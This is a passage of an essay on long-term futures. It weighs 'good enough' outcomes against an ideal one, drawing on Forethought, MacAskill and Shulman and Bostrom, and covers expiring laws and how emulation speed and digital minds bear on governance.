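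Much also depends on whether there is a limit to how good the world can get. In Forethought's example with three moral views, a common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the best possible value on the two views with an upper limit, but only 0.01% on the view without one, because it uses a single solar system, a tiny part of what people could use. If each view gets equal weight, the utopia achieves about 53%. Forethought considers this way of averaging arbitrary, and thinks the most plausible alternatives would give more influence to the view without a limit. On that view, a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, though hardly any electorate would vote for that gamble.

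### The case for good enough

People can agree on minimum standards much more easily than on an ideal. Forethought itself lists many outlooks that see the present world as deeply flawed for different reasons, from religious conservatism to environmentalism and socialism. Their supporters could not agree on a plan for the best possible future, but most could support laws against starvation and torture. If institutions had to pursue one group's ideal, everyone else would have a reason to fight for control of them.

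Enough wealth would also let those with very different ideals each get most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds that might have superhumanly strong claims to resources, and consider a compromise that gives these minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Somebody who cared only about total welfare would get about 99.99% of what they wanted, and ordinary humans might get more than 90%. If the economy had grown 100,000-fold, 0.01% of it would still be ten times today's output. Emulations with ordinary human needs would have no claim to such a large share, so an agreement with them should be easier.

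A stable and adequate world can also keep improving. MacAskill thinks committing to one vision of the ideal now would be a great mistake, because people know so little about what the best futures would be like. He aims instead for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes. It would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views and major choices still open. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that people can still be likely to hit a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few.

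This defence fails if an adequate world becomes permanent too soon. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of a major improvement and a 1% chance that somebody fixes the existing order for good. The improvement then comes first with a probability of about

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 67%.

Faster minds would not change these odds if they sped up both processes equally. But rulers who never age and can restart their most loyal officials would make a permanent order more likely.

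Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Governments started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

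Laws on emulations that expire after a set number of years would also have to specify whose years count, since 20 calendar years are a century of experience at five times human speed. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Letting a law expire would not bring back a deleted copy, though, and it might be impossible to recover a distant star from whoever had settled it. Legislators could experiment with voting rules or working hours and correct their mistakes later, but they would need to be much more cautious about deletion and claims in space from the start.
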